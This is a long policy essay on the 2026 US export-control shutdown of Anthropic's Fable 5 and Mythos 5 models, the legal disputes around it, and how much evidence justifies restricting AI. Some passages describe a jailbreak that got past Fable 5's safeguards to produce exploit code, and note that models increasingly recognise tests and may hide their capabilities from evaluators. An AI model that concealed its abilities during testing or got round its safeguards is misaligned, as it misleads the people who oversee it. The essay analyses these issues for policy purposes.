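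Access to the models returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that Anthropic's cooperation had "yielded significant progress" and that the company had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A third letter, dated June 30, withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

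Accounts differ on how long the shutdown lasted. Fortune reported two weeks, while Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported 18 days. The controls were in place for 18 days, from June 12 to June 30. The public regained access to Fable 5 a day later, but the partners on the June 26 list could use Mythos 5 again two weeks after the controls began.

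### Two accounts of the evidence

Sacks gave the fullest public version of the administration's case, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets his account beside Anthropic's. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the administration and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave users of Fable 5 the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware reports Sacks as saying that the administration then imposed the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had repaired the safeguards.

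Anthropic had already given its account on the evening of the shutdown, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a particular behavior, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of behaviors. It said government, private and in-house testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, though it expected that somebody eventually would.

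Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic conceded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact its first statement had left out. But Anthropic had by then repeated the exercise on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration.

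The two sides largely agreed about what the underlying model could do. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The two sides disagreed about whether the jailbreak let a member of the public use that ability through Fable 5. If the retests are right, what Amazon's researchers obtained added almost no risk, because anyone could have got it elsewhere.

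The retests do not fully resolve the government's concern, because they covered only what the jailbreak had produced so far. Officials could reasonably ask what else it might unlock, though nobody has published evidence that it could unlock anything more dangerous.

Outside opinion mostly favored Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. However, Anthropic had chosen to show Moussouris the report, and the people who signed the letter may not have examined the evidence.

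Whether Anthropic "refused to fix" the fault depends on what it could have done that Friday. It needed about two weeks, working with the government, to train and test a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests than before. Anthropic could not have repaired the fault within 90 minutes, so it had to decide whether to withdraw the model because of a threat that nobody had described. Officials disagreed. One source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided everything by pausing access.

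Anthropic's strongest argument was that every model on the market has some narrow jailbreak, so a government that recalled models for having one would end up recalling all of them. The administration's best answer is that its rule was narrower. An official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because none passed the bar that Mythos had set. A government can coherently tolerate a weak safeguard on a weak model but not on the strongest one. But a company could follow such a rule only if it knew where the bar was and how severe a jailbreak had to be to justify a recall, and in June the industry had no agreed scale for severity.

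Commerce defended its decision in July without adding evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export control bureau, BIS, told a House committee that the decision came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reports. He said such evaluations were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department. The government has published no CAISI evaluation that supports the June 12 letter. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

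Personal relations also seem to have mattered. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), personality differences contributed to "a blunt instrument being hastily deployed". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, already in court with Anthropic over the supply chain designation, publicly celebrated the control. His reaction is a good reason to want the evidence made public, though it doesn't prove that Commerce acted from spite, since Hegseth did not write the letter.

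### The law behind the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell an individual company that it now needs an export license. The letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or a chance to comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. They are often a first step toward a public rule.

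Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds this letter cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that section. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither depends on a national emergency, so Trump did not have to declare one.

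The second ground partly fits the facts, since a military intelligence service would want a model that is good at hacking. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including Canadian programmers and British civil servants. Mayer Brown's lawyers knew of no precedent for that. He may have done so because spies can hide their nationality, but he did not give a reason.

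The first ground raises a procedural question. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters don't require one. That may be true of the letters in general, but it doesn't settle whether Commerce can use one to skip the steps Congress required for this particular power.

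### Whether using a model is an export

The larger doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Shipping the weights of Fable 5 to a laboratory in Beijing would be an export on almost any reading. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts too, so a license requirement could reasonably cover foreign employees who work with the weights. But an ordinary user never receives the weights. She sends a question to a computer running Anthropic's model and gets back an answer.

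BIS had long treated this kind of arrangement as outside its rules. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Legislators would have had little reason to pass the bill if Commerce already had that power.

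Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's most likely reply, which relies on distillation. A rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access could amount to handing over the technology slowly. Anthropic has complained of Chinese companies doing this. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. With a lot of effort, an engineer can work back from object code to something like the source, yet the rules don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model an export if the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make showing object code one.

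Rozenshtein suggests another argument the government could make. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and tools for cyberattacks can be controlled items. An answer that helps someone build such a tool might then be an export, whatever the model's status. This argument is legally stronger, but it supports a ban on dangerous answers, which Fable 5's safeguards were already meant to block. To justify cutting off every foreigner, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards didn't work, and the evidence for that is disputed. The essay in Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention individual answers.

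An emergency declaration might not have helped Commerce, because IEEPA has its own exception for "informational materials". Commerce had a plausible claim to authority over the weights but a weak one over ordinary use, and it was the ban on ordinary use that took the models offline.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, depended on Fable 5. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. The company sued the US government in Washington on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's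 powers under the 2018 law, among others. Anthropic took no part in the case.

A week later Commerce lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the suit. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers as saying the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge has ruled on that question. An order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can rule on it, so Commerce could use the same legal theory again before any court has tested it.

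### How specific the claimed danger was

By December 2026 the administration's public statements answered some of the six questions that make a claim of danger specific.

| Question | What officials have said | What they have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Military intelligence services in China, Russia and similar countries | Why the ban had to include everyone else |
| By what route? | Getting past Fable 5's safeguards to reach Mythos's abilities | How much of those abilities the jailbreak unlocked |
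| Against what? | Nothing specific | Which programs or networks were at risk |
| How much harm? | The jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable | Any estimate |
| How soon? | Soon enough to demand action within 90 minutes | Whether anyone was preparing an attack |
| How much more than existing tools? | No other model was at Mythos's level | Whether the jailbreak yielded anything that weaker models couldn't |

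The answer in the last row matters most because if foreign spies could get the same results from Kimi K2.7, keeping them away from Fable 5 would have gained the United States very little, unless the jailbreak unlocked more than anyone has shown. The four House members raised this issue on June 18, asking whether the ability was unique to one model and whether Commerce had tested the others by the same standard. They also asked what would have to happen for the restrictions to end.

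Officials may have had better answers that they kept secret. Intelligence about a planned attack, for instance, would be a good reason to act quickly and say little in public. But they could have shown it privately to a judge or to members of Congress, and the House members had offered to attend a classified briefing. Kessler did not claim to have such intelligence when he testified in July. He spoke of the risks of disseminating the model, which is a claim about capability.

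### Whether it was an emergency

By the administration's account, the events of June 12 come fairly close to an emergency, because the danger was both grave and too urgent for ordinary procedures. The strongest hacking model in the world was on public sale, and its main protection had failed. Every hour gave more people a chance to find the same jailbreak. If all that was true, it would have been absurd to wait for a rule to go through public comment.

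On Anthropic's account, there was no grave danger, so the government had no need to act quickly. The events of that week give this view some support. Officials had known of the release in advance and, by one report, approved it. They left GPT-5.5 alone, although Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws. They lifted the controls after Anthropic added a filter against one technique, which is a small fix for a national security threat. Fortune reports that Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, but nobody could use that as a test for the next model.

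No federal statute let officials suspend a model for a few days while they examined a jailbreak. Export law was the nearest available power, but it applied only to foreigners, and the worry was about anyone with bad intentions. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a Russian officer, and restricting only foreigners would have left the American with access. The order protected against such a criminal only because Anthropic couldn't separate its foreign users from its American ones.

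The mismatch also made the order more disruptive. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, lost access to them. A narrower power, such as one to briefly suspend only the public model, would have let the institute and the defensive partners continue their work. Anthropic accepted such a power in principle, writing on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. Amodei had called for such a process in an essay days earlier.

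### The framework nobody outside can read

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites Axios reporting that the administration approved a general release by July 8. OpenAI had no legal duty to accept the request, which delayed the public release by about twelve days.

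In early August, officials completed the framework for the review that Trump ordered in June, but they did not plan to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. Within days, De Mooy criticized the secrecy in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), outsiders still could not tell by mid-October which models the framework covered.

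Adam Conner, who wrote both that article and the one for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the result is in effect a licensing system. Officials set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when the public can use a model. He worries that a president could give his own party's campaign organization a new model before an election and keep it from the other party. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects that nobody can check whether it was.

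A developer may still decline to take part, and the order gives the government no power to punish it for doing so. OpenAI's staged release could have been simple prudence about a strong model. But Kessler made declining sound risky. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next company come forward, he answered that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the June letter had earlier told Axios.

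A licensing system normally has a duty to get permission, a penalty for going without it, published conditions and a way to appeal. The framework has no formal duty, no published conditions and no known appeal, but it has something like a penalty, because Commerce has shown what it can do to a company that refuses. For a developer that wants to know its legal position, this is worse than an open licensing law, though it is also easier to defy if the company is willing to go to court. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an orderly process the country would get whatever a White House under pressure could put together quickly. Sacks's fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing also looks well founded, although the export control he defended in June did much to bring that about.

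### A request about codes

In early December, similar pressure appeared in research that no company was about to sell. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

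In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) traces the request to private conversations that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company paused.

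The public warnings were hard to reconcile. On December 2 the NSA called the companies' discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the NSA and two other federal bodies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat that same day. Both statements can be true if an attack would need rare skill or enormous computing power, but readers had to guess whether that was the explanation.

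In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings and consulted officials about what to disclose. They announced no pause, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Newer encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, don't share the weaknesses, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

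The danger is in some ways more specific than the one in June, because the people who found the weaknesses know the target, the likely attackers are foreign governments, and the remedy already exists. The case for keeping the details secret is strong, since publishing the method would help attackers before most organizations had switched to the remedy. The case for pausing the research is weaker, because a pause protects the public only if the American companies are far enough ahead that nobody else will find the same thing first, or if thieves are likely to steal it from them. A pause also delays the discovery of further weaknesses that defenders would want to know about.

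No report describes a legal order behind the request. The request was milder than the June letter because the companies could refuse without breaking a law, but it also left them nothing to challenge in court. The public learned of it only through leaks. VandeHei called the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking", but also compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime" that had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. On December 8 the agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

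## When it is reasonable to act before the evidence is strong

The government had Fable 5 taken offline before anyone showed that it had helped an attacker. Officials were right not to wait for a victim if the danger was real, but if it wasn't, customers needlessly lost the product for almost three weeks. Governments will face the same choice with later models, and researchers disagree about how much evidence officials should wait for.

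### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no particular policy. Its description of the problem is fairly uncontroversial, since its writing group included both Stephen Casper, who argues against waiting, and Sayash Kapoor, who argues against precautionary restrictions.

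Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence either. The models tested in the laboratory trial with novices were old by the time the results came out. Tests may even become less reliable while an official waits for them to improve, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

### The argument against waiting

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that governments can set the standard of proof so high that they never collect any. They cite, among other examples, California Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Newsom wrote that the state's approach had to be "based on empirical evidence and science".

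They argue that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because developers choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, and lawyers warn companies against writing down dangers because a written warning can help the other side in court. A clean record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

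Casper and colleagues also point to industries that demanded more proof in order to delay regulation, as happened with tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested after his veto, describes two of these cases in detail. One tobacco executive wrote that "doubt is our product". ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

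These cases show that a demand for proof can be insincere, but such a demand can still be justified. Because the warnings in these cases turned out to be right, the cases don't show how often early warnings are right. The tobacco and oil companies were also hiding evidence they already had. An AI company may be doing the same, but for several of the disputed dangers, quite possibly nobody has the evidence yet.

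Casper and colleagues' most useful distinction is between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, much as a food law might ban an ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, often by requiring documentation, as nutrition labelling rules do for food. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, since those rules produce the missing knowledge.

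They list 15 such measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In February 2025 they judged that the United States had only one fully in place, a government institute for AI safety. State laws have since added several others.

Critics worry that the information will lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, it will be because the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This is a good answer when a legislature has to vote on the heavier rules, but a weaker one when officials already hold a broad power, such as the export controls used in June, and can act on a company's report immediately without persuading anyone.

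### The argument against precaution

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for restraint in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread through society roughly as earlier technologies did, and they think some feared disasters are speculative, meaning that we don't know whether the risk is really zero but could find out through research. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the doubt. They consider a catastrophe caused by a model pursuing the wrong goals to be the most speculative AI risk.

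They also object on moral grounds that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Someone worried about a dangerous model could answer that releasing it also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. The moral objection is therefore weaker when tests have shown what a model can do than when a restriction is based on a guess.

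Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb attacks and recover from them, rather than restrict models. For example, better screening of synthetic DNA orders would help against any would-be bioterrorist, whether or not they used AI. They also warn that keeping powerful models in a few hands creates single points of failure. A society that relies on secrecy has no other defense if one company's weights leak.

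A year later they explained when stronger measures might be justified. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they answer the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers set it apart from normal technologies. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it does three things:

- it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not demonstrated;
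- it burdens companies that make a tool, although someone else would do the harm;
- it bypasses normal government processes, for example through an emergency declaration.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a measure needs more justification the more of these features it has. The June letter to Anthropic had the first two and largely had the third, because it took effect at once without public notice. A state law that requires incident reports has much less of each. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves placed the voluntary review of new models, then only a rumor, fairly low on the scale.

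Their deeper worry is that, because AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, a system built to control it could permanently expand the state's power over what people may build, publish and research. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the encryption controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. An essay on the legal site Lawfare similarly argues that state AI laws tend to stay on the books unless legislators give them an expiration date.

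Like the tobacco story, these examples are selective, since they are all cases in which the fears were exaggerated. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the proposal for resilience also has a practical weakness. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and the federal government has been bad at providing them. A program that Congress might fund next year would do little to protect a hospital with unpatched software next month.

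### Rules that produce evidence

Bommasani and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened, noting that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. The comparison is too favorable to AI forecasting, because physicists can calculate a bomb's effects, while nobody has an equally reliable theory of what a model will lead people to do. But their general point is sound, since tests, simulations and comparisons with past technologies can all justify some action before anyone gets hurt.

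Bommasani and colleagues give the early internet as an example of a missed chance. Researchers had warned about its poor security for years before 1988, when a student released a program that spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted him but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and they became much harder to fix once the internet was a commercial network. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the opportunity to make good rules doesn't last forever. They recommend publishing more safety information, independent assessment of models, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, but take no position on any particular bill.

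Narayanan and Kapoor support much the same list. They describe transparency as "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk and want governments to adopt what they call evidence-seeking policies. The two camps therefore agree on most of the mild measures but disagree about restrictions, which clearly require more evidence, though nobody has settled how much.

### A rule for deciding how much is enough

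A simple rule from decision theory gives a rough answer. A measure is worth taking when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × e × L > C

Here p is the probability that the model is dangerous, meaning that it will cause a large loss if the government does nothing. L is the size of that loss, counting only what the model adds to existing risks. The share of the loss that the measure would prevent is e, and C is what the measure costs, including the benefits people lose. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which a measure pays for itself:

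p* = C / (e × L)

A measure that imposes little burden needs little evidence to justify it, and the evidence needed grows with the burden. An ineffective measure may never be worth taking, however strong the evidence of danger is.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of $50 billion.

| Measure | Cost (C) | Share of loss prevented (e) | Loss prevented if the model is dangerous | Probability needed (p*) |
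|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | $10 million | 1% | $500 million | 2% |
| Delay | $500 million | 10% | $5 billion | 10% |
| Recall | $5 billion | 25% | $12.5 billion | 40% |

Suppose officials initially believe that 5% of models of this kind are dangerous. This would justify a reporting duty but not a delay, which would cost $500 million to prevent an expected loss of $250 million.

Suppose a model fails a safety test that catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 20% of harmless ones. If 50 of every 1,000 such models are dangerous, the test catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 190 of the 950 harmless ones. So 235 models fail, of which 45, or about 19%, are dangerous. Many people would guess something closer to 90%, because they forget how many of the models are harmless.

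Suppose the model also fails a second test, which is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Of the 45 dangerous models, about 40 fail again, and so do 38 of the 190 harmless ones. The probability of danger is now about 52%.

| What officials know | Probability of danger | Measures worth their cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the starting estimate | 5% | Reporting |
| One failed test | About 19% | Reporting or delay |
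| Two independent failed tests | About 52% | Reporting, delay or recall |

In the last row, a recall at 52% is better than doing nothing, but a delay is better still if one is available. Compared with a delay, a recall prevents another 15% of the loss, or $7.5 billion, and costs another $4.5 billion. That is worth it only if the probability of danger is above 60%, so an official who compares a recall only with doing nothing will order too many recalls. A third independent failed test would raise the probability to about 83%, which is enough to justify a recall.

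The same example illustrates Casper and colleagues' argument that a lack of evidence can be a reason to require tests. At 5%, officials should not delay the model. But if they test it first and delay it only if it fails, there is a 23.5% chance that the result will change their decision. Averaged over all 1,000 models, this policy prevents $225 million of expected loss per model and costs $117.5 million in delays. Testing is therefore worth up to about $107 million per model, even though the initial evidence supports no restriction. The argument works only if officials are willing to let a model proceed when it passes.

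Officials could also publish the thresholds before they have the test results. People who disagree about whether a model will fail may still agree about what should happen if it does.

### When nobody knows the probability

The obvious objection is that the 5% starting figure is made up. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a fatal problem for real decisions about AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

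The rule can't produce a reliable number from unreliable ones, but officials only need to know whether p is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. Suppose experts' estimates range from 0.5% to 20%. All of them would reject a recall, which requires p to be above 40%, but they would split over a delay and over reporting that cost $10 million. If reporting cost only about $1 million a year, roughly the burden of the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, the threshold would fall to 0.2%, and all of them should support it.

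The share of the loss that a measure prevents is just as uncertain, and people argue about it less. If rivals or open models will match a restricted model within a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a delay helps only if defenders use the time to repair their systems. If they don't, and the delay prevents 1% of the loss instead of 10%, the threshold rises from 10% to 100%, and even certainty that the model was dangerous would barely justify the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that some restrictions make disasters more likely by concentrating the technology in a few companies. In that case e, the share of the loss prevented, is negative, and no amount of evidence that the model is dangerous would justify the restriction.

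Real tests mostly detect abilities, but p is the probability of a loss. Suppose only one in five models with a certain hacking ability would cause the loss, because in the other cases safeguards hold or attackers choose other tools. Even proof of the ability would then raise p only to 20%, which is enough for a delay but not for a recall, and repeating the test can't raise it further. To justify a recall, officials would need a different kind of evidence, for instance that the safeguards had failed or that thieves had the weights. This is why it mattered so much in June what the jailbreak of Fable 5 had unlocked.

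### When the harm can't be undone

The rule treats each decision separately, but some decisions remove later options. A company cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, for example, so a delay before publication may prevent much more of the loss. If it prevented 25%, the threshold would be 4%, and the starting estimate of 5% would justify a delay even without a failed test. The 25% figure is reasonable only if something useful happens during the delay, such as a test that could stop the publication.

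Bad rules can also be hard to undo, and Bengio and colleagues warn in their report about entrenching measures that don't work. This is a reason to favor restrictions that expire automatically. If a four-week delay turns out to be a mistake, four weeks are lost, but a licensing agency created by mistake may still exist in twenty years.

Very large losses create a different problem for the rule. If L is $50 trillion instead of $50 billion, the probability needed for a recall falls from 40% to 0.04%, or one in 2,500. Hardly anyone can say with confidence that an imagined disaster is less likely than that, so anyone with a frightening enough story could justify almost any power. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the calculation becomes absurd if people treat extinction as an infinite loss.

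The court rulings on lead and benzene suggest that officials could require less evidence when the possible loss is larger, but only if they first have facts about the particular model.

### When the tests share a mistake

The jump from 19% to 52% depends on the second test being independent of the first. If both tests come from the same team or use the same simulated network, a harmless model that fails one by mistake will probably fail the other. If 60% rather than 20% of the harmless models that failed the first test also fail the second, the probability after two failures is about 26%, well below what would justify a recall.

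Repeating one test has the same limitation. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had the same error in the setup of the Zero Energy network, so officials can learn no more about the error's effect from all 12 than from one.

Several tests can also miss a dangerous model for the same reason. In the example, a model that passes the first test has only about a 0.7% chance of being dangerous, assuming the test catches 90% of dangerous models. If models recognize the test and hide what they can do, it might catch only 30%, and a pass would lower the probability only from 5% to 4.4%. A second test that the models also recognize would hardly help. Officials should therefore want tests that differ in who runs them, what they measure and how easily a model can recognize them, even if each is a little less accurate.

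### When officials misuse the power

The calculation so far assumes that officials want to get the answer right. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Cato Institute, 2026), Londoño argues that the June shutdown shows the risk of assuming this. An administration that can act without a public standard of danger can also punish a company it dislikes.

One response is to include the risk of misuse in the cost of a recall. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a recall is political punishment, and that such a recall does an extra $5 billion of damage by scaring off investment and silencing critics. This adds $1 billion to the expected cost and raises the probability needed from 40% to 48%. On these figures, the 52% from two failed tests is still enough, by four percentage points.

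But this probably understates the problem, because officials who want to misuse a power will also choose the numbers. They can call an ordinary jailbreak a cyber weapon, set the loss at $50 trillion and keep the test results secret. A higher threshold won't stop them if nobody can check the calculation. Londoño proposes that Congress set clear standards and require officials to publish their reasons and allow appeals. He opposes approval requirements like those for new drugs, but thinks even those would be better than the current arrangement because officials would have to follow known rules.

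Mild measures also do the least harm if they are misused. An official who abuses a reporting requirement can waste a company's time and perhaps leak its secrets, but can't take its product away.

### Amodei's argument that the evidence has arrived

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks mild measures alone are no longer enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on his new essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on June 10, two days before the government shut down his company's models. In the essay, he argues that the right kind of rule depends on how clear the risk is.

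In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. But it didn't know what form the risks would take, or how to test for or reduce them. A detailed law would probably have required pointless work and missed the most important dangers. He says this had happened with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policies. He thinks that under a fixed list of requirements, the ones that matter little will very likely take up 95% of the effort. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and incidents, so that lawmakers could write better rules later.

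Amodei goes on to say that "now the risks are clearly here." His main evidence is Mythos Preview and its effect on cybersecurity. He compares AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, and wants mandatory outside testing and for the government to have the power to block models that present unacceptable risks. He also warns against getting ahead of the evidence again. He writes that future models may call for much stricter controls, but that for now policy should address the dangers emerging today.

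Amodei makes two claims that bear on the rule. The first is that evidence has raised the probability of danger. The second, which may matter more, is that a better understanding of the danger has made it possible to design measures that prevent more of the loss. In 2023, even a government that was almost certain AI would become dangerous would have had no good reason to impose a particular safety requirement, because it didn't know which one would help.

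The argument is persuasive for hacking, because testers can now specify what a model can break into and public tests show rapid progress. It is less persuasive for the other dangers he wants the law to cover, which are biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the rest. He writes only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. By his own reasoning, the law should respond to these dangers with rules that produce evidence, and his proposal partly does so by making testing mandatory. A power to block a model over loss of control is harder to defend until testers agree on what a failure would look like.

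*Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) had already described a further problem with his airplane comparison in May. Federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while AI developers often replace their models within months. If the delay in the worked example lasts a month and each further month costs as much, a year's delay costs $6 billion. That is more than the $5 billion in harm it would prevent even if the model were certainly dangerous. A binding review could pay for itself only if it were much faster than aircraft review or much better at preventing harm.

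Other critics question Amodei's motives. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former White House adviser, called Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", in which a company uses regulation to serve its own interests. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that stricter rules would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has rejected the idea that the only choice is between regulation that concentrates power and the wide distribution of AI.

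His financial interest is a good reason to discount his own estimates of the danger. It doesn't affect evidence from people without that interest, such as the UK institute's tests of OpenAI's models. The critics' point matters more for the cost of a binding rule. If mandatory tests cost $20 million per model, that is 4% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, and 0.1% for one that earns $20 billion. A government that counts the testing bill but ignores the competitors who drop out will underestimate the rule's cost and impose it on weaker evidence than it should.

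## How a law could define an AI emergency

In June 2026 officials used an export control law to stop two models. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the government improvised with legally questionable powers and gave Anthropic no due process, and it wants Congress to fix this soon even if the June decision was justified. By early December there were at least five proposals for a power designed to stop dangerous models. None had become law, and they differ most on what has to happen before anyone can use the power.

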